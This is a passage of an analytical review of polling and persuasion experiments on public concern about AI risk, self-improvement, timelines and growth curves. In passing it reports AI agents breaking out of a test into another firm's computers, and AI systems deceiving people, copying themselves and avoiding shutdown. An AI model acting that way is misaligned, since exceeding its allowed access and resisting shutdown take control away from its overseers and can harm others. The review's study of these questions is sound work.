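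So in 2024 fewer than one in ten Swedes expected uncontrollable AI on a timeline close to the one that worries advocates. The survey had no "don't know" option, so some of the 66% may not have known. Three-quarters of the people invited did not complete it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

### What people think about AI improving itself

A person could answer any of those questions without having heard of recursive self-improvement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes much closer to that topic. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

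Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled humans across many tasks, while "Superhuman AI" far exceeds them and designs even better AI systems. The second description also said that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. It didn't mention that other researchers doubt this. Respondents then rated a list of risks as good or bad reasons not to develop each kind of AI. For expert-level AI, 59% called "systems improving without human permission" a good reason, and for superhuman AI, 64% said the same of "systems improving beyond human intervention".

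Self-improvement didn't stand out from the other risks. It ranked last of six for expert-level AI and second to last for superhuman AI, though only five points separated the highest and lowest risks on each list. Respondents also readily accepted reasons to develop AI, and 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Most importantly, someone can think self-improving AI would be a good reason to hold back without expecting it to happen.

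The survey's findings on whether a fast transition will happen are discouraging for advocates. According to Bryson Gillette's summary, few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though the questionnaire described that as a common view among researchers. Respondents also expected superhuman AI to take much longer to arrive.

There may be a similar gap in the Swedish answers. Only 28% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, while 34% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In the usual warning, AI first matches human researchers and then improves itself beyond them, so one would expect the first number to be at least as high as the second. The wording may explain this, since "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, and a machine could escape control without being able to do either. But many people may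 also picture an uncontrollable machine as something from a film, and not connect it to the gradual automation of research.

Surveys don't clearly show that learning more about AI makes people take self-improvement more seriously. Bryson Gillette found that 75% of people with high "AI knowledge" scores called superhuman self-improvement a good reason not to develop it, compared with 52% of those with low scores. But the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who were already alarmed would tend to score well. In Sweden, people who rated their own knowledge more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later.

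### Why worry doesn't become a priority

The Argument's poll shows most clearly that people can think AI is dangerous without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the magazine's survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

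By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is around 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with around 5% of everyone else. These estimates are rough because the published figures are whole numbers, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to how people ranked AI. Most voters who put AI in their top two apparently had something other than extinction in mind.

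The low number shows that people rank AI below other issues when they have to choose, but it doesn't mean they don't care about AI. A voter who can choose only two issues may pick prices and health care and still care a good deal about AI.

Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. Jain compares the issue to abortion, where ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. A March Quinnipiac University poll fits this explanation, though one survey can't test it. It found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

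If that is right, warnings about an intelligence explosion are at a disadvantage, because nobody can see one in their own life until it is under way. Some people may also doubt that they can do anything about it. Theusch told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Importance ratings don't show people's priorities, though advocates sometimes quote them as if they did. Respondents can call every item on a list important, and many evidently did in an AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Roughly as many said so about protecting workers, and most said so about the environment and economic growth.

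The 6% figure predates the autumn, and AI may well have moved up the ranking since. In June, 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that they expected AI to become a more important political issue. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of adults said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. But people can follow a story closely and still vote based on other issues, such as food prices, so neither poll measures where AI now ranks.

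### How wording changes the answers

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI review of polling, warns that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. It also notes that the vast majority of survey questions about AI measure what people think rather than what they feel or do.

The AI Policy Institute's June survey asked about similar policies in several ways. It polled 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people choose to join, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Across eight questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 78%, for mandatory safety standards over no regulation, to 59%, for national security testing of the most capable models. The institute attributes this range to framing, but framing is only part of the explanation because the eight questions also describe different policies.

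The forced choices between two policies are more revealing. Support for a ban rose or fell enormously with the alternative.

| Proposal | Alternative on offer | Chose the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% |
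| Ban local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% |

Campaigners for a halt and campaigners for ordinary regulation could both cite that table. The 63% probably reflects people's dislike of having no rules more than their desire for a ban. The "no regulation" option was also unattractive because it put all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

The institute found the highest levels of agreement with statements presented without an opposing argument. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, which is hard to object to if nobody mentions a drawback. Eighty-four per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. This second statement combines two claims, so people who accepted only one had no way to say so.

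Support for AI safety rules doesn't always fall when people are told the rules could slow AI development. In October 2025, 76% of 2,000 adults said that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, according to Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025). When the same people had to choose between faster AI progress and more government oversight, 54% chose oversight, 23% chose speed and 23% were unsure. Yet 86% told Quinnipiac University Poll in September 2026 that they supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Quinnipiac mentioned the slowdown but asked only whether people supported or opposed the standards, while Demand Progress made people choose between oversight and faster progress. "Government oversight" may also appeal to fewer people than "independent safety standards".

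Some poll wording leaves respondents hardly any choice. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 77% of adults said in May 2025 that they wanted businesses to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". This wording combines going slowly with getting it right, and nobody wants businesses to get it wrong.

Experts are just as sensitive to wording. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2116.

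Three of the groups that ran or sponsored these polls want particular policies. The Future of Life Institute and Demand Progress campaign for them, and the AI Policy Institute argues for AI safety rules while describing its research as independent. Their surveys deserve extra care, especially where they supply background information or choose the alternatives respondents are offered. But the public's preference for more regulation also appears in other polling. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

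### Why some people rejected the extinction warning

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the objections by theme in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The percentages below are shares of the 31% of the new sample who disagreed.

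The most common objection, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Many people reacted to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, although some worried about other harms. About 22% said AI was not a threat yet, and 9% thought people would keep it under control. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction, so the "crackpot" reaction that advocates fear was rare, at least in writing.

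The "not yet" group matters most for a warning about speed. One respondent pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people treated AI's present weakness as reason enough not to worry now, and did not discuss how soon it might improve or how long preparation would take. One answer to them is that an intelligence explosion could make AI improve suddenly. The researchers suggested an answer that requires people to accept less, that preparations have to start well in advance even if the danger is far away.

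Some of the 2023 objections are much harder to defend now. Public models complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, so Siri is no longer a fair measure of what AI can do. In the summer of 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another firm's computers, and at first neither company knew. This weakens the objection, raised by several respondents in 2023, that AI would only do what people programmed it to do.

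The objection about other priorities has held up better. It doesn't depend on AI being weak, and voters polled by The Argument three years later still ranked other issues higher, including most of those who expected extinction. Better evidence of what AI can do may persuade people who said "not yet", but it gives people with other priorities no obvious reason to rank AI above war or climate change.

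## Whether the arguments change minds

Rethink Priorities asked people to explain views they already held, while other researchers have shown people an argument and measured whether their views changed. On average, people who see an argument raise their estimate of the danger, usually by less than ten percentage points. In the two studies that counted how many people changed their answer, most did not. There is little evidence on whether arguments about the speed of AI progress change minds, and most of it comes from one informal survey.

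### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 AI Impacts tested its ten arguments for existential risk on Americans. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, with 500 in the main one. People first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

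One of the ten arguments, "loss of control via speed", was that rapid change would leave people too little time to make real choices, and that a future they don't choose would probably go badly. AI Impacts doesn't mention self-improvement in its summary of this argument, so a reader could accept all of it while assuming that human researchers will do all the AI research.

In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate of the risk after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The three arguments that raised estimates most were the one about speed, the one that AI could give some people the power to impose a future others would find catastrophic, and the one that AI would hasten the invention of dangerous technologies, which is also partly a claim about speed. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a competent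 agent with bad goals came next. The argument from expert opinion came last, possibly because it included risk estimates of around 5%, lower than many readers' own.

This ranking is too affected by chance for advocates to rely on. Dividing 500 people among eleven texts (the ten arguments and a sham one) leaves about 45 for each. If 20% of those 45 raise their estimates, the standard error (how much that figure typically varies by chance) is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 45, or about 6 percentage points. Even if all eleven texts were equally persuasive, the highest and lowest results would typically differ by about 19 points, and the speed argument would have a 3 in 11 chance of ranking in the top three.

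Even the overall rise could be due to chance. In a sample of 500, the percentages correspond to roughly 100 people going up and 75 going down. If everyone who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in fifteen.

The sham argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, though AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Some may just have found it a good argument about music. Either way, a high rating doesn't mean an argument made anyone more worried. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

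The answer format also affected people's estimates. Their estimates changed more in both directions when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. When they chose from buttons showing ranges, they gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because two of the buttons were for risks below 5%. An average change of 1.3 points is small compared with effects like these.

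### What counterarguments do

In the first, much smaller round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall in later rounds.

A split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries, so this result is more reliable than the ranking of arguments. The cause is less certain because AI Impacts compared one round with another instead of randomly giving some people the counterarguments, and the sample of 40 people was very small. The objections also appeared last, without replies. A reader of the post suggested printing a reply under each one, which might cancel or reverse their effect.

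The objections to the speed argument needed little detail, which is worrying for advocates who lead with speed. One of the two that AI Impacts lists is a single sentence saying it isn't clear that AI will bring very rapid change. Anyone can raise that objection in a television interview, but answering it properly takes several minutes.

In June 2023, four AI researchers debated whether AI is an existential threat at a live Munk Debate that gave both sides equal time. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it is, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it isn't. Beforehand, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% sided with Bengio and Tegmark. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but three points is the net change, and many people could have switched in opposite directions.

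The vote is poor evidence in any case, because the voting system failed at the end and organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody knows how many people replied. Karl von Wendt, who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, suggests a reason for the result that should be properly tested. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), he says he thought newcomers would have found their case hard to follow, whereas almost everyone already knows the reply that people have always been afraid of new technology.

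### Articles and videos

News items have produced larger shifts than AI Impacts' summaries did. Alexia Georgiadis tested ten news items for a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks. Georgiadis recruited 500 American or Dutch adults, 50 for each item, and asked them the same questions before and after they read or watched their item (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did.

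Georgiadis also asked people to list events that could cause human extinction. After seeing an item, an average of 40% of people moved AI up their list or added it, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. If ten equally effective items were each shown to 50 people, the best and worst results would typically differ by about 21 points by chance. The actual gap was 38 points, which suggests that some items were more effective than others, but differences between the Dutch and American samples may also have contributed.

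A CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings seemed to do especially well, and readers of the summary disagreed about why. One credited Hawking's reputation. Another replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, the filmmaker who wrote about Good's change of heart. On that view, the video worked because Barrat explains things well.

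The list question probably exaggerates the effect. Only about 7% of people mentioned AI beforehand, but someone who has just watched a video about AI ending the human race will naturally think of AI when asked what could cause human extinction. That answer reflects recall more than a change of priorities. The scoring also counted only movement towards concern, so a person who moved AI down the list counted as showing "no effect". The extinction estimates don't have that flaw, but the study had no comparison group, so the 6.8-point rise may not all be due to the items. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and one commenter warned that its unweighted samples are unusually liberal and educated.

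Georgiadis's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, ran a second round in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items. The average extinction estimate rose after every item, by amounts ranging from about 4 points for a Fox News article to 11 for an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The share who listed AI before seeing anything grew from about 7% in December 2022 to 12%. The group attributed this increase to coverage of ChatGPT, though the first round also included Dutch participants.

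The largest reported effect comes from asking people afterwards whether they were persuaded. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk. Reading the text and answering the questions took about three minutes. Seventy-nine per cent said the reading had made them more concerned. But Wilson did not measure their concern beforehand, and three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", while only one was "less". Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives. When AI Impacts asked people for a number before and after, only 20% gave a higher number the second time.

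Wilson's most effective text was a story about people gradually losing control of AI, which is nearly the opposite of a warning about sudden progress. But the effects of the four texts didn't differ significantly, so this result is no better a guide to choosing a message than AI Impacts' ranking.

### Newcomers and experts

The best evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade comes from a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026) report their answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before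 and After a Public Event*.

Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The abstract reports a larger rise in the median, from 50% to 70%. But participants chose from seven bands, such as 40–60%, and those medians are the midpoints of two neighbouring bands, so the median rose by only one band. Most participants (54 of 89) chose the same band both times.

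| How much people had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. The survey design may exaggerate this pattern, because participants reported their prior knowledge only after the event. Those who had just heard a lot of new and persuasive material might well have decided that they had known little beforehand.

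The fall among experts amounts to two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the objections raised on stage, such as the claim that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. They may be right, but a more mundane explanation for why none of the ten experts went up is that they had heard Soares's case before.

This audience is a poor basis for generalising. Its members chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already above 50% when they arrived. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%, though the Harvard version also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Ninety-three per cent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a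 global priority, so agreement had little room to grow, and it rose to 96%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured rise overstates the real one.

Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The polling was anonymous, which helps, but people had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted to persuade them. This study had no comparison group either.

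The Harvard result suggests that a warning can still have an effect after people hear objections, even though estimates fell when AI Impacts listed counterarguments. The difference may be that Soares could answer each objection as it came up, but the audiences were so different that this is only a guess. An easy test would be to give readers the same objections with and without replies.

A larger experiment found less difference between newcomers and everyone else. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander tested essays on AI risk on about 3,000 of his readers. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* explains that the last digit of each person's birth date decided which of five essays they read. Four were about the dangers of AI, and the fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point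 scale, and all four AI essays did better than the placebo. Among people with only "a little familiarity", concern rose by 0.8 points, which Alexander didn't consider very different.

Alexander surveyed the participants again a month later and found that about two-thirds of the effect remained. That is encouraging for advocates, although more than a third of the original participants didn't answer the second survey. The participants were also regular readers of a blog that had often discussed AI risk, and one of the essays was Alexander's own. Almost all of them had already heard of the debate, so "newcomer" meant something different here than it would among ordinary voters.

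Professional expertise seems to be a bigger obstacle to persuasion than familiarity with the debate. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary of alignment fears by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

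None of the readings produced a statistically significant change, not even Russell's, which respondents found the most convincing. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern. Field thinks the lack of change shows how firmly experts hold their views of what AI is. The sample may be part of the explanation, since only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the questions after the reading. The survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

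Several objections were common before the readings and survived them:

- 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI.
- 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined it as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.
- 37% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own.
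- 35% agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

Yet 77% also said technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of the people who held these objections can't have dismissed the subject. An argument about speed mainly answers the second objection. It doesn't answer people who expect AI to remain a tool, because AI could improve quickly and still be one. Some respondents rejected forecasts based on growth curves outright, and one complained that the reading would "extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints". Field's survey predates the 2026 measurements of automated AI research, so "too far away" is probably a less common answer now.

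Among the experts Field surveyed, those who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less dismissive of the risks. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought they could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that advocates should teach the basic concepts first. But people who are already worried are more likely to learn the terms, and some of the respondents were safety researchers who use them at work. The Harvard newcomers changed their views a lot after one conversation, though they presumably knew less of the vocabulary than Field's experts.

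Much longer exposure to the arguments didn't produce agreement either. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

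Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted that theoretical arguments with several steps were much use for predicting the future. The case for an intelligence explosion is that kind of argument. Real demonstrations, such as an evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown, would have moved them more. The institute picked these people for their strong disagreement, so less committed experts may be easier to persuade.

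### Belief in self-improvement itself

None of these results shows whether talking about self-improvement helps. The Harvard talk came from a book whose argument depends little on an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts tested fast change without saying what would cause it. Aschenbrenner's essays do predict that AI will automate AI research, but Field asked people about risk, goals and off switches, so the nine answers might not show whether the essays had convinced anyone that AI would improve itself.

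The 2016 blog experiment comes closest to directly measuring whether the arguments change minds. It asked readers about the steps of the argument separately, with answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
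| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers found a jump within one year the hardest claim to believe, both before and after reading the essays. Belief in it still rose as much as belief in any other claim, while belief in a 30-year transition didn't change. So essays can apparently make a fast jump seem a little more plausible. But Slate Star Codex doesn't compare the placebo group with the others on this question, and the essays that emphasized a particular step more weren't detectably better at persuading people of it. Alexander suspected that people who became more worried in general might have raised their scores for every step. If so, the higher score for fast progress could be mostly a result of fear rather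 than of any argument about speed.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers more directly about the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In 2023 the median researcher thought there was a 41–60% chance that this was broadly correct. The median had been in the same band in surveys going back to 2016, despite all the developments in AI over that period. It could have moved within that 20-point band, however, and the surveys stopped well before companies began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. Researchers were more doubtful about a sudden jump, with a median estimate of a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level.

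Nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of the self-improvement argument. Such an experiment would need two warnings of the same length that end in the same danger, with only one explaining that AI would take over AI research and speed up its own development. A third group would read a different warning, such as one about jobs, and a fourth would read something unrelated. Researchers would then ask separate questions about whether people believed the claim about self-improvement, how worried they were, and where they ranked AI among other issues.

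Such an experiment would also have to be much bigger than most of those above. AI Impacts had about 45 readers per version. If one version led 20% of readers to raise their estimate of the danger and the other led 25% to, researchers would need about 1,100 readers per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

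## Dates, growth curves and scenarios

Fast AI progress is hard to picture, so advocates often make their warnings concrete by naming a year, showing a rising curve, or telling a story about how events might unfold. Political scientists have run an experiment about AI that tested the use of dates. Most of the good evidence on curves and stories comes from older experiments on other subjects.

### Naming a year

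In psychology, construal level theory predicts that a threat will affect people more strongly if its date is close, because people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. Someone moving house, for example, thinks about a fresh start when the move is a year away and about boxes when it is days away. The theory implies that people will worry more about AI that is two years away than about AI that is decades away, and will want more done about it.

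Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment with 2,440 US adults in March 2024 and published the results in *The Journal of Politics*. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract. Three randomly assigned groups each read that "transformative AI" would bring job losses in a different year: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no timeline. The texts cited experts and named jobs including software engineer, legal clerk, teacher and nurse. All participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

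Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a timeline, these people were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of policies to deal with it.

In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2060 was the only date that by itself produced a statistically significant rise in worry. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. They may be right, but this result is a weak reason to use distant dates, because a significant result and a non-significant one can differ very little. If participants were split evenly, each group had about 610 people, and comparisons between groups of that size could easily miss an effect smaller than a sixth of a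 standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The experiment is therefore good evidence that close dates don't have a large benefit, but they could still have a small one.

The evidence also dates from early 2024, when most people had known about ChatGPT for little more than a year. Someone who hears "2028" today has seen AI do much more. But 2026 is nearly over and teachers and nurses still have jobs, so a person who remembers the earlier forecasts has a new reason for doubt.

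The results apply only partly to the risk of extinction. People can believe that AI will destroy many jobs and still think their own is safe, as many of Quinnipiac's respondents did, and retired people have no job to lose, whatever the year. But nobody can expect to be spared by human extinction. The policies also differ in how familiar they are. Many Americans had opinions about a universal basic income long before they read about transformative AI, but fewer have settled views on how governments should test AI models.

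On the other hand, construal level theory makes the same prediction for any threat, so its failure here is still informative. Menon and Zhang also say their result fits a larger literature in which making a risk feel closer often fails to increase support for addressing it. And if people rejected the 2026 date as unbelievable, they would probably find a claim that AI might kill everyone within two years even harder to believe.

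Predicting when powerful AI will arrive is also different from predicting how fast it will improve. Menon and Zhang varied the arrival date but didn't test whether it matters to people that AI might go from matching human researchers to far exceeding them within months.

Reports of new advances also tell people that AI is moving quickly, without naming a year. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) describes a spring 2024 experiment in which 1,491 Americans read three short news excerpts, one each on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI advances and half about other science in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating.

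The dating result is less dramatic than it looks because readers were comparing a product with a piece of biology. The AI excerpt was about romances with chatbots, and the other was about the brain chemistry of love. The medical excerpts were better matched. One was about an AI system that detects cervical cancer, and the other was about an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer. Nearly all of the mistrust in the medical comparison came from women. On the topic of language, much of the mistrust came with fear, while in medicine the main difference was that people were less excited about the AI.

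This suggests that an announcement of an impressive new system can make people warier of AI before any advocate warns them about it. But Nikolova and Angrisani asked whether people trusted the innovation, not whether they believed AI would keep improving or trusted those who warn about it.

### Why people misjudge growth curves

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people short series of numbers and asked them to continue the pattern by intuition. One series, described as a pollution index, went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the index passes 22,000. Their paper, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, reports that it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to answer with less than a tenth of the correct figure.

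Psychologists now call this exponential growth bias. In the original experiments, the bias got worse as growth got faster. People made the mistake with graphs as well as with numbers, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growing quantities improved their guesses. Three years later, Wagenaar and Timmers found that extra data points didn't help either. So an advocate who only shows people a chart may get very little across.

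Kinniment and colleagues at METR put the longest time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have been 13.5 hours 3.6 months earlier. Someone who assumes linear growth will expect it to rise by another 13.5 hours every 3.6 months.

| Assumption | Now | In one year | In two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 27 hours | about 272 hours | about 2,740 hours |
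| Doubles every 7 months | 27 hours | about 89 hours | about 291 hours |
| Adds 13.5 hours every 3.6 months | 27 hours | 72 hours | 117 hours |

In the first row, the time horizon doubles 3.33 times in a year, which multiplies it by about ten. The result is roughly a month and a half of full-time work, while the straight-line guess is less than two weeks.

The middle row uses METR's original 2025 estimate of the long-run trend. That trend is also exponential, but after a year it is much closer to the straight line than to the fast curve. So someone can overcome their growth bias and still not know which curve is right. An advocate who says "it's exponential, so expect 272 hours" is also assuming that the recent doubling time will hold.

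A 2026 survey suggests that the public expects much slower AI progress than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. But the public's median forecast for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

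Those public answers are hard to reconcile. The public expected the doubling from 1.5 hours to 3 within about eight months, but expected the increase from 3 hours to 8, which is less than one and a half doublings, to take another decade. Even adding 1.5 hours every eight months would reach 8 hours in early 2029, so growth bias can't be the whole explanation. People may expect progress to stall, or they may not have compared their two answers. The experts' forecasts have a milder version of the same mismatch.

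The best evidence that correcting the bias can change policy views comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans pictured the spread of the virus as roughly linear. Instructing people to avoid that mistake raised their estimates of its growth, which in turn raised their support for social distancing. The result is encouraging, but everybody already agreed that more infections were bad, and infections grew over days. A listener can understand how fast an AI time horizon is rising and still see no reason to fear it.

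The scale of a chart's vertical axis also affects how well people understand growth. Exponential growth curves upward ever more steeply on an ordinary scale, but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same amount. In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed people Covid-19 deaths on one scale or the other. Those who saw the logarithmic version understood the pandemic's past course less well, predicted its future less accurately and wanted different policies. Specialists like the logarithmic version of METR's chart because it makes a steady trend easy to see, but it is probably the wrong version for a general audience.

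### METR's chart as a public message

METR's chart has reached people well outside AI research. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article from April, describes it as an obsession among researchers and Wall Street investors. Optimists have used the chart to argue that human-level AI is close, worried people have cited it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and executives have changed company strategy because of it. METR's own researchers were more restrained when the reporter asked how likely an intelligence explosion was to start in 2026, giving answers from less than 1% to around 10%.

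One of the chart's main authors set out the common misreadings in a January note, METR (2026). Four of them matter most for a public message:

- A time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that AI works alone for 27 hours. The hours are a skilled person's, and AI usually finishes much sooner.
- It doesn't mean that people can hand over any task of that length, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.
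- It doesn't apply to all kinds of work. Time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The note gave one model about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.
- Twice the time horizon isn't twice the automation. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so that each rescue takes longer.

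The third mistake spread as soon as the chart appeared. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that social media posts claimed the results covered tasks in general, though METR's paper did not. None of the posts Marcus had seen considered that results from software might not carry over to other tasks.

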